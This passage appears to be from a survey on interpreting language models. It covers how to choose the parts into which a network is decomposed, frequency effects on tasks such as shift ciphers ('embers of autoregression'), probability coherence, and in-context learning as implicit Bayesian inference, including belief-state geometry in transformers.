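Williams and colleagues think feature splitting looks like a failure only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. In their view, mechanisms contain other mechanisms, and none is more mechanistic than the rest. The size of part that matters most depends on the purpose, and controlling a model's output may require different parts from understanding how it generalises. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

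The best case for a privileged size of part begins with compression. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that these leave a structure inside it that researchers can find. They argue that this structure has a unique ideal explanation, which they call the "ur-explanation". An explanation is faithful to the network if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer and its result matches the network's final output. On this view, some parts belong to the network's own procedure, while others exist only in our description. Evidence from Bricken and colleagues could support this. They trained two transformers from different random starting points and gave each a dictionary of the same size. The typical feature in one had a counterpart in the other with an activation correlation of 0.72, compared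 with 0.46 for neurons.

This is good evidence that such features are better units than neurons, but it does not support any particular dictionary size. Both dictionaries had 4,096 entries and came from the same method, so the shared size and method could have imposed the same divisions on both networks. Matching activations does not identify the right size either, because dictionaries of several sizes can approximate the same layer.

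Compression could do more, but only after we decide what to count. In the example of colours and shapes, if all nine combinations are equally common, naming an object takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits with the nine-entry dictionary. Naming its colour and then its shape takes 2 log₂ 3 bits, which is the same. The six-entry dictionary is better only if we also count the bits needed to write down the dictionary, and the nine-entry one is better if we count active entries, as sparse autoencoders do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a related point, that one can interpret a network only after choosing a scale and a measure of precision, and that both choices depend on the interpreter's goals. Even with a unique ur-explanation, researchers would still have to decide how finely to describe it.

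The failures of sparse autoencoders do not prove Williams and colleagues right, however. The method failed to find the correct dictionary even in artificial data where one existed, so its failure to settle on one dictionary for a language model is weak evidence that no correct one exists. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

Parts of many sizes can be useful, but some ways of dividing a system are better than others. McClamrock says that an explanation at any size must come close enough to the system's actual behaviour, and must not miss important generalisations or bury them in detail. Explanations in terms of single neurons often do badly on the second condition. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' transformer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so describing the network neuron by neuron spreads each of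 these subjects across many parts and mixes it with others.

The key matrix from the grid has a different problem. A head compares queries with keys through the product of its query matrix *W*<sub>Q</sub> and its key matrix *W*<sub>K</sub>. Multiplying the key matrix by any invertible matrix *M*, and compensating in the query matrix, leaves that product unchanged:

$$(W_Q M^{-\top})(W_K M)^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

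The head then behaves exactly as before, although every number in both matrices may be different. The way the key matrix represents the preceding token is therefore arbitrary, and only the pair of matrices has a definite function. This is true whatever the researcher's purpose, so some ways of dividing the network into parts are better than others because of the network itself. But this does not single out one size of part, because the pair of matrices, the whole head and the two-head circuit all have definite functions.

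## Predicting behaviour from the problem a network was trained to solve

Developers rarely know what a given attention head is for, but they know what problem they trained the model to solve. Researchers can therefore start from the problem, without looking inside the network. They state the problem, derive the ideal solution, use it to predict how the network will behave, and compare the prediction with what the network does. The algorithm or the implementation may explain any mismatch.

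*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls this the teleological approach, from the Greek for "goal", and illustrates it with Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later. Knowing this about how they live, we would expect them to remember places well, even if we knew nothing about their brains. Biologists have found that they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on stored food.

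### Three meanings of "function"

Applying this approach to a network requires some care with the word "function", which can mean three things:

- The training objective is, for most of a language model's training, accurate prediction of the next token.
- The input-output map is what the finished network computes. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, for every possible prompt.
- The attributed goal is what an observer takes the network to be doing, such as counting, translating or decoding a message.

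A cash register's designer wanted it to add, it does add, and the shopkeeper uses it to add. In a language model, the training objective, the input-output map and the user's goal differ. If a user lists 29 letters and asks how many there are, and the model answers 30, the answer is wrong by the user's goal. The input-output map can't be wrong, because it is what the network computes, and here it gives 30 the highest probability. The training objective rewarded good predictions over a huge body of text, very little of which consists of lists with their exact lengths.

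Davies and Khakzar's "desired mapping" is a goal that people attribute to a network, while Ku and colleagues treat the training objective as the network's function. An explanation at Marr's computational level needs both a map and a reason for it, so it has to derive features of the map from the objective. It may also show why the map falls short of the user's goal. McCoy and colleagues compare this shortfall to back pain, which people suffer because they walk on two legs with a mammalian spine that evolved for walking on four.

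### Why a language model favours probable answers

McCoy and colleagues define the problem using three factors that the psychologist John Anderson proposed for analysing minds: a goal, an environment and limits on computation. For a language model, these are next-word prediction, internet text and the transformer architecture. Next-word prediction is also called autoregression, and the "embers" in the paper's title, "Embers of Autoregression", are traces of it in tasks that seem unrelated to predicting words.

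Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. Decoding is deterministic, as each coded message has exactly one correct answer. McCoy and colleagues treat the model's task as finding the most probable output for a given input, and rewrite it with Bayes' rule:

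$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \;\propto\; P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The prior, P(output), measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. If the network had learned the cipher perfectly, the likelihood would be zero for every answer except the correct one, and the prior would make no difference. But it learns the cipher from a limited number of examples, so its estimates will be imperfect. Several answers then have a likelihood above zero, and the prior helps to choose between them.

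One of McCoy and colleagues' test sentences contains the phrase "their names were chanted for security reasons". In rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", which differ by one letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's likelihood is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 for "changed", and that "changed" is a hundred times more probable in this sentence. Multiplying likelihood by prior probability gives a ratio of 0.9 to 2, so the model gives "changed" about 69% of the probability. GPT-4 did answer "changed". On sentences altered like this one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

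McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level. They expect the network to behave like a system that combines a prior and a likelihood, but they do not claim that it calculates them.

The derivation leads to three predictions. Accuracy should fall when the correct answer is improbable text. It should also fall on tasks that are rare in the training data, even if they are no harder, because the model has had less chance to learn the likelihood. The probability of the input should matter less, because networks often generalise to new inputs of a familiar kind. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores from 2023, including a pair of counting scores from Ku and colleagues.

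| Task | What varied | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | The answer: a natural sentence or a jumble of words | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer: a natural sentence or a jumble of words | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters | The answer: 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Sorting words | The task: alphabetical or reverse order | 80% | 32% |
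| Forming acronyms | The task: first or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | The input: a natural sentence or a jumble of words | 21% | 11% |

Several checks suggest that frequency in web text matters more than difficulty. GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers with 82% accuracy for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but only 2% for a shift of 2. Web pages often use shifts of 1 and 3 (Julius Caesar used 3), but rarely 2. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy followed the correct number's frequency in web text (rank correlation 0.84) more closely than the number's size (0.70). Sorting numbers serves as a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers equally well in both directions.

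The errors also fit the derivation. On rare cipher shifts, GPT-4 often produced famous quotations, once answering with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. If a model has learned almost nothing about a cipher, every answer fits the message about equally well, so its output depends almost entirely on the prior.

Other results fit less well. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that OpenAI's training data may have had a different mix of documents. GPT-4 also sometimes put words about codes into its answers, such as "decryption" where the message said "decision". "Decryption" is the rarer word, so the general frequency of text can't explain the mistake. The model apparently carried over the topic of ciphers from the prompt.

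McCoy and colleagues had to estimate how often each task appeared in training by searching public collections of web text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which training runs differed only in how often an added task appeared. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger models learned rare tasks much better than smaller models did.

However, these results could also arise from training objectives other than next-word prediction. In a follow-up study of five models, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any statistical learner would probably be sensitive to the frequency of tasks.

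### Reasoning models on the same tests

After training a reasoning model to predict the next word, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems through a chain of thought, a series of written steps before the final answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model was much more accurate than its predecessors, but its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

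The difference between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared for o1-preview, perhaps because the tests had become too easy. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model again sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens on some rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. McCoy and colleagues did not repeat the counting test on o1-preview.

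A later study, *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), reports a mistake by GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model that can write out its steps. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, it described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The right answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", so the model had replaced a meaningless string with an English word. *CipherBank* (2025), which tested models including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, found that they often made errors when decoding names. Models that lean on the prior would be expected to make such errors, because the surrounding words rarely reveal a name, but this is weak evidence without a comparison between probable and improbable names.

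Base models, which are trained only to predict the next word, also show frequency effects, though these vary by grammatical construction. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether models still prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones when the words are rarer. Across seven base models, average accuracy fell from 80% with common words to 66% with the rarest on one test of passive sentences, but rose from 86% to 89% on a test of sentences with "there" as an empty subject.

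Reasoning models have improved greatly since o1-preview, and a model that can run code can count a list exactly, so none of these accuracy figures describes the best systems of 2026. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that one case is harder than another for a given model. Testing this claim on a stronger model requires tasks on which the model still makes mistakes, or a measure of effort such as the number of reasoning tokens.

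### Coherence tests

A researcher can also derive an ideal solution from the rules of a domain, as Marr did when he matched the rules of shopping to the properties of addition. For judgments of probability, the rules include

$$P(A)+P(\neg A)=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(A)+P(B)=P(A\wedge B)+P(A\vee B),$$

where ¬A means that A does not happen, A∧B that both events happen, and A∨B that at least one does. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.7 and the chance of no rain at 0.4, the total is 1.1. At least one answer must be wrong, and nobody needs to know the weather to prove it.

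Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 questions of this kind in experiments that Ku and colleagues describe. Its judgments about related events systematically violated the rules of probability, in much the same directions as people's do. When they asked GPT-4 the same question many times, its answers varied most for events it judged moderately likely and least for events it judged nearly certain or nearly impossible, as people's answers do.

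Similar tests exist for other domains. Like people, language models are more likely to accept an argument as valid if they agree with its conclusion, although validity depends only on the argument's form. When choosing between gambles, models almost always picked the option with the highest expected value if they wrote out their reasoning. Otherwise, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Ku and colleagues connect such results to the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, its use on a particular occasion. A model that fails a badly worded question may still have the ability being tested.

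A model can be coherent and still badly mistaken. If it gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.99 and no rain 0.01, it is coherent because the two probabilities sum to 1. An incoherent model may also be doing well on its training objective. People wrote most of the training text, and their probability judgments are incoherent, so an excellent predictor of that text should reproduce some of the incoherence. Incoherence is therefore a failure only relative to the goal of following probability theory, which the observer attributes to the network.

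### Adding the cost of computation

An ideal reasoner would consider every possibility, but people and networks have limited time and memory. Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Griffiths set out for human psychology, makes these limits part of the problem. It asks which procedure π gives the best result after subtracting the cost of running it:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\text{value of the result}\mid\pi\big]-\text{cost}(\pi)\Big)$$

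A person might judge the probability of an event by imagining *N* cases and reporting the share in which it happens. If the true probability is *p*, the answers have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* around it. Each extra case reduces the error but takes effort. If the effort of one more case counts as much as 0.0025 of squared error, the best number of cases for an event with *p* = 0.5 is √(0.25/0.0025), or 10. Answers are then typically off by about 0.16. A judgment that looks careless by the standard of probability theory can therefore be the best use of effort.

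This procedure also produces the inverted U, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at one half and zero at both ends. The deviation from the ideal thus suggests an algorithm, which Ku and colleagues describe as the purpose of resource-rational analysis. But the evidence for this algorithm is weak. Any unreliable judgment on a scale from 0 to 1 has less room to vary near the ends, so many other procedures would produce the same shape.

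Researchers can directly measure how much computation a reasoning model uses by counting the tokens it generates before answering. In all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. This may be a sensible allocation of tokens, since a model needs to do more work when the prior is of little help. McCoy and colleagues treat the token count only as a sign of difficulty. Showing that the allocation was optimal would require measuring how much each extra token improves accuracy.

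### Does all behaviour have a function?

James McClelland and colleagues objected to this style of explanation in *Letting Structure Emerge* (2010), a paper about human cognition. They argued that thought and language emerge from many simple processes, none of which is a thought. On this view, probabilistic models can show what would be optimal under certain assumptions, but the entities in those models are abstractions, occasionally useful but often misleading. Some behaviour may result from how the mechanism works without solving any problem, and a functional explanation of it would be only a plausible story.

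The effect of the problem on behaviour is easier to test in neural networks than in brains, because we know a network's objective and can change its mechanism while keeping the objective fixed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models of three architectures during training. The models' predictions went through similar phases, which were largely accounted for by simple statistics of words and short word sequences. This suggests that the prediction task shapes these phases more than the architecture does. But for two of the three architectures, Mamba and RWKV, the study tested only small models of up to 169 million parameters.

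Another result supports McClelland. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, some training runs included the same total number of examples of a task but spaced them differently, such as one in every batch or a hundred in every hundredth batch. Models with longer gaps between examples ended up worse at the task. The objective and the overall frequency were the same, so neither can explain the difference, which depends on what a network loses between groups of examples. Explaining it requires an account of how training selects a solution as well as of the problem.

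McCoy and colleagues accept that goals will not explain every property of a language model, and they note that similar explanations in evolutionary biology can mislead. But they count the architecture as part of the problem, which would let them explain some mechanical quirks. A defender of resource-rational analysis could do the same by adding a new resource limit. However, if researchers can revise the limits after each surprising result, they can make any behaviour look optimal. The approach answers McClelland's objection only when researchers fix the limits in advance or measure them independently.

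### Whether a probability is a theory

A second objection comes from research on human reading. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, and Surprisal Theory holds that words with higher surprisal take more effort to read. Psychologists now often calculate surprisal with language models and call the result a computational-level theory. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that this is not a computational-level theory, because a number from an opaque model does not explain why the computation is performed and reveals too little about the function for others to work out its properties.

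Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three small language models with data on how people complete unfinished sentences. The final predictions of two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92. But when the researchers converted each layer's activations into provisional predictions, Pythia's probabilities for the human answers rose gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. They conclude that researchers should not treat surprisal from different models as interchangeable.

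A widely used set of reading times was misaligned by one word, so researchers were comparing surprisal with the reading time of the wrong word. Surprisal still seemed to predict the data well. A theory that predicts which words are hard to read ought to have been more sensitive to the mistake.

Differences between layers are not a strong argument against a computational theory, since Marr expected different algorithms to compute the same function. Supporters of Surprisal Theory also justify it by deriving surprisal from the work of revising one's beliefs about a sentence's structure. The objection is more convincing against choosing whichever model best fits the reading times, because a good fit explains neither what the model computes nor why readers should compute the same thing.

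The embers account does better here because it concerns the network itself, whose objective we know, and gives a reason why the prior should affect a deterministic task. It also predicted specific errors, such as "changed" for "chanted". For accuracy, though, it predicts only which of two cases will be harder. Nobody could have derived GPT-4's 51% and 13% from the training objective, because those figures depend on how well the network had learned the cipher.

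## In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

When researchers know the process that generated a network's training data, they can calculate the best possible forecast and compare it with the network's. This lets them make more exact predictions than the embers account allows. They have taken this approach furthest for in-context learning, where they treat the prompt as evidence about an unknown source.

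### The posterior predictive

Suppose that 80% of the balls in one urn are red, 20% of the balls in another are red, and all the others are blue. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a ball, puts it back, and draws again. Both balls are red. The first urn gives two reds with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and the second with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the first. These updated probabilities, 16/17 and 1/17, are called the posterior. The posterior predictive is the forecast of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities:

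$$P(\text{red}\mid\text{two reds}) = \tfrac{16}{17}\times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{17}\times 0.2 \approx 0.765$$

The forecast was 0.5 before any draw and 0.68 after one red, and it approaches 0.8 as more reds appear. The forecasts improve with more data even though the rule that produces them never changes, just as a language model's predictions improve over the course of a prompt while its weights stay the same.

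Training rewards this kind of forecast. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short proof. If a share *p* of the training sequences that begin with a particular context continue with red, a predictor that gives red the probability *q* has an average loss of −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*) on those sequences. This loss is lowest when *q* = *p*, which is the posterior predictive probability of red. In the urn example, a predictor that treats the first urn as certain after two reds, and so gives red a probability of 0.8, has an average loss of 0.549 nats, compared with 0.546 for the posterior predictive.

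So the account supplies both the "what" and the "why" of Marr's computational level. But the proof describes the best predictor, which a real network may not match because its capacity and training are limited. As the urn example shows, a cruder rule can predict almost as well. The hypotheses are about the source of the data, so the account does not imply that a network is uncertain about its own weights.

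### A prompt as evidence about a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, were the first to apply this idea to prompts. Given a prompt with "Albert Einstein was German" on one line, "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" on the next, and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody had trained it to learn from lists of examples. Xie and colleagues attribute this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. A short biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts such text well must infer what kind of document the text belongs to, and it can make the same inference from a prompt.

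Their theory uses hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that nobody can observe, and emits a token at each step. Xie and colleagues call a set of transition probabilities between the states a concept. They imagine that each training document comes from drawing a concept at random and then running the corresponding hidden Markov model. A network that has learned this mixture continues any text with the posterior predictive:

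$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

However, a prompt is not a typical document. In a biography, "German" leads to an occupation, but in the prompt it leads to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can succeed despite such jumps, under these assumptions:

- The network fits the pretraining distribution exactly.
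- The concept behind the prompt is one of the concepts in the pretraining data.
- A delimiter, such as a new line, separates the examples, and no rival concept makes delimiters much more likely than the prompt's concept does.
- Each example starts in roughly the way that text starts after a delimiter in pretraining.
- Under the prompt's concept, every transition between hidden states is possible, and so is every token.

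The theorem also requires the prompt's concept θ* to be distinguishable from every rival θ. For examples of *k* tokens, this means

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence that the tokens of one example provide for the right concept over the rival. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The right side limits how much the unnatural jumps can mislead. For comparison, each draw from the 80% urn favours that urn by an average of 0.6 ln 4, or about 0.83 nats. The evidence would still accumulate if something between the draws could mislead the observer by at most 0.5 nats each time, but there would be no guarantee of this if it could mislead by 1 nat.

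When the condition holds, the weight of each rival concept falls exponentially with the number of examples, and the network's most probable answer converges on the most probable answer under the right concept. Longer examples provide more evidence, and both their inputs and their answers contribute to it. If some concepts are too similar to distinguish, they also predict similar outputs, so the extra error is limited and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*k*.

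The theorem concerns only the most probable answer after an unlimited number of examples. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that later researchers relaxed the theorem's assumptions, and that one analysis bounds the error by log(*N*)/τ for a mixture of *N* components and a prompt of length τ. The urn example shows why such a bound is plausible. The average over *N* equally likely sources gives any sequence at least 1/*N* of the probability that the true source gives it. The total extra loss from not knowing the source is therefore at most log *N*, however long the sequence is. With two urns, the extra loss is at most 0.69 nats in total, or less than 0.07 per draw over ten draws.

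Xie and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial dataset with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Small transformers learned in context, and so did LSTMs, older networks that read one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory. Both were more accurate with more or longer examples. In-context learning failed when the training data contained only one concept or consisted of random transitions. It also failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in the training data, so these networks could only use prompts to select a concept they had already learned.

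The results also show how much depends on assuming an exact fit. In one comparison, a 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on ordinary text and answered about 85% of the prompts correctly, while an LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 answered about 96% correctly. Prompts are improbable text under the pretraining distribution, so a network can handle them badly with little effect on its training loss. Rearranging the same four examples also changed the accuracy of a small transformer by 10 to 40%, which a theorem about unlimited examples cannot explain.

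### The martingale test

Researchers don't know a real language model's prior, so they cannot calculate the correct posterior predictive. They can still test for properties that any Bayesian forecast of a certain kind must have. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests one such property, which applies to exchangeable data. The order of such data carries no information, as with draws from an urn or the results of patients in a trial.

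For exchangeable data, a Bayesian forecast should stay the same, on average, when the forecaster generates further observations and adds them to the data, because generated observations contain no new information. In the urn example, the probability of red after two reds is 0.765. If the forecaster generates the third draw, it is red with probability 0.765, which raises the forecast for the fourth draw to 0.791, and blue with probability 0.235, which lowers the forecast to 0.68. The average is 0.765 × 0.791 + 0.235 × 0.68 ≈ 0.765. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property, and a forecaster without it cannot be Bayesian for exchangeable data. They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the rest. If the property fails, the conclusion about the drug may depend on the order in which the model generates the missing results.

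One study gave Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a list of observations, had each model continue it many times, and tested whether the average value and the correlations between values drifted along the continuations. A reference Bayesian model provided the range of results expected by chance.

With 50 observed coin flips and continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within the expected range, although GPT-4 often did not. Deviations were more frequent with continuations of 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly, even though the continuations were only half as long as the observed data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

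Falck and colleagues expected errors to accumulate over long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of at least one error over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. They therefore concentrated on short continuations. For the same reason, the failures on Gaussian data are more informative than the failures on long series of coin flips.

As GPT-3 and Mistral saw more flips, their uncertainty about the coin shrank at close to the Bayesian rate. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 reduced their uncertainty too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips.

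Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but their test shows only that the models do not behave like a Bayesian who knows that order is irrelevant. Web text also contains lists with trends, lists that alternate, and "random" numbers that people made up. An ideal predictor of web text would give such patterns some weight, so its forecasts could legitimately drift. The sequences in Xie and colleagues' theory are not generally exchangeable either. The test therefore refutes the claim that a user can treat the model as a sound statistician when the data are exchangeable, but not the weaker claim that pretraining pushes a model towards the posterior predictive for its training text.

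### Wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem of the unknown prior by training small networks on artificial tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate. They call these tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels".

One task uses a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network is given some pairs and predicts the output for a new input. Each output can occur only once, so the ideal forecast divides the probability equally among the outputs not yet used. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain and the ideal uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so the network cannot have memorised them. In another task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states and five symbols. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the difference between the network's uncertainty and the ideal over all positions.

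Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, added uncertainty about the type of rule. In one of their tasks, a mapping of 16 symbols is equally likely to be a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol and wraps around, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. There are only 16 rotations but 16! arbitrary mappings, so the probability of a rotation rises quickly when the observed pairs fit one. It is 15/16, or about 0.94, after two such pairs and 0.995 after three.

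| Task | Network | Average error in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one mapping (Agarwal and colleagues) | Transformer | 0.003 |
| Hidden Markov model, 20 steps as in training | Transformer | 0.000075 |
| The same, 50 steps | The same transformer | 0.029 |
| Hidden Markov model, comparison of architectures | Transformer | 0.049 |
| The same | Mamba | 0.024 |
| The same | LSTM | 0.411 |
| Rotation or arbitrary mapping, fixed numbers as symbols (Dalal and colleagues) | Transformer | 0.12 |
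| The same, symbols that change meaning in every sequence | Transformer | 1.28 |

Transformers of about 2.7 million parameters can evidently match a posterior predictive very closely, though the precision varies a great deal. On hidden Markov models, the error of Agarwal and colleagues' best transformer was about 650 times smaller than that of the transformer they used to compare architectures. Two forecasts can be equally uncertain and still differ, because a forecast can be confidently wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions on the two tasks, and found average divergences of less than 0.001 nats.

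Dalal and colleagues' transformer failed at the rotation task when the symbols were renamed in each sequence, and even a version with 316 million parameters did not overcome the problem. Renaming makes no difference to an ideal reasoner that knows the new order of the symbols, which a header in each sequence supplied. When the symbols had arbitrary names that stayed the same throughout training, the error fell to 0.009 bits. The transformer also succeeded with changing symbols when the rule was that applying the mapping twice returns the original symbol, because the network can check this rule without arithmetic. It apparently could not combine reading an unfamiliar order with modular arithmetic. The two versions of the rotation task have the same ideal solution, so the difference in performance must come from how the network works or how it learns.

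### What matching outputs leaves open

Agarwal and colleagues state that their claim concerns the network's input-output function. Even a perfect match with the posterior predictive would leave the algorithm open. In the urn example, one procedure multiplies the odds by 4 after each red ball and divides them by 4 after each blue. Another counts the reds, subtracts the blues to get *d*, and calculates the forecast only at the end:

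$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{0.8\times 4^{d}+0.2}{4^{d}+1}$$

The two always agree, and a large table of answers would also agree with them on short sequences.

An experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows this difference in trained networks. They trained a second transformer, with no attention in its top two layers, on hidden Markov models. At the training length of 20 steps, its error was 0.0016 bits. At 50 steps, its error was 1.79 bits (the highest possible uncertainty is 2.32), compared with 0.029 for the ordinary transformer. The two networks computed nearly the same function at the training length, but their procedures generalized very differently to longer sequences.

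Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, point out that different posteriors can produce the same forecast, so matching forecasts do not determine what a network "believes" about the source. For example, one observer may be certain that a coin is fair, while another thinks it is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first flip, but their forecasts differ once they have seen the result.

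Aswadi and colleagues recover the whole posterior by letting a network continue a sequence many times. The share of heads in each long continuation is one sample from the network's implied posterior. They trained a transformer on coins whose bias was equally likely to take any value, then showed it 32 flips with 5 heads. The samples closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of about 0.18. Starting from an empty prompt, the same method recovered the prior. The method measures the prior that a network has acquired, which can favour the particular tasks it was trained on over the wider family they came from. But it uses only the network's outputs, so it adds detail at the computational level without showing the steps by which the network produces its predictions. It also requires the network to treat the data as at least approximately exchangeable, which Falck and colleagues found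 that large language models often did not do.

### Belief states in the residual stream

An ideal predictor of a hidden Markov model keeps track of a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether trained transformers encode these belief states in their activations. When a token *x* arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief η, a row of probabilities, into the new one:

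$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting *x*, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Their main test is a process called Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. Suppose that at each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token its new state favours with probability 0.6, and each other token with probability 0.2. An observer begins with a belief of ⅓ for each state. After the token A, the belief is 0.6 for the state that favours A and 0.2 for each of the others. After a second A, the belief in the state that favours A rises to 0.73. If the second token is B instead, the belief is 0.32 for the state that favours A, 0.51 for the state that favours B and 0.17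 for the third.

Any such belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token moves the points in the triangle in its own way, and repeating these moves produces a pattern that contains copies of itself. The set of all possible beliefs is therefore a fractal. Researchers can derive its shape from the process that generated the data, without reference to any network, which gives them a very specific prediction.

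Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3 sequences and recorded its final residual stream, which had 64 entries per token. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these entries that best matched the correct belief for each sequence. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal. Regression on many activations can find patterns that are not really there, so they ran several controls:

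- The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture or the regression alone.
- A regression fitted to 20% of the data still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%.
- When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

A second process emits two random bits followed by a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. For an observer who knows the position in this cycle, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The transformer's activations preserved such distinctions. Distances between its representations corresponded closely to distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95) and much less to distances between next-token forecasts (*R*² = 0.31). No single layer encoded all the belief states, and Shai and colleagues found them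 only by combining the activations of every layer.

These results are evidence about what the network represents, but they do not establish the steps of its computation. Shai and colleagues note that they did not test whether the network uses the encoded beliefs to perform Bayesian updating. In the urn example, the log odds are *d* ln 4, so a researcher could decode them perfectly from a network that only subtracts the number of blues from the number of reds. The prediction problem does not determine the representation either, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit process perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Trained networks do encode them linearly, so this must be a result of their training and architecture.

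### Updating beliefs with attention

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, while an attention head draws on all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a single-layer transformer reconciles the two.

They found two different fractals in the residual stream. The one after the MLP matches the ideal beliefs. The one after attention, but before the MLP, has a different shape. They explain it by assuming that attention computes the best belief it can reach by adding a separate correction for each token:

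$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\Big[\Pr(S_d\mid Z_s=z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\Big]$$

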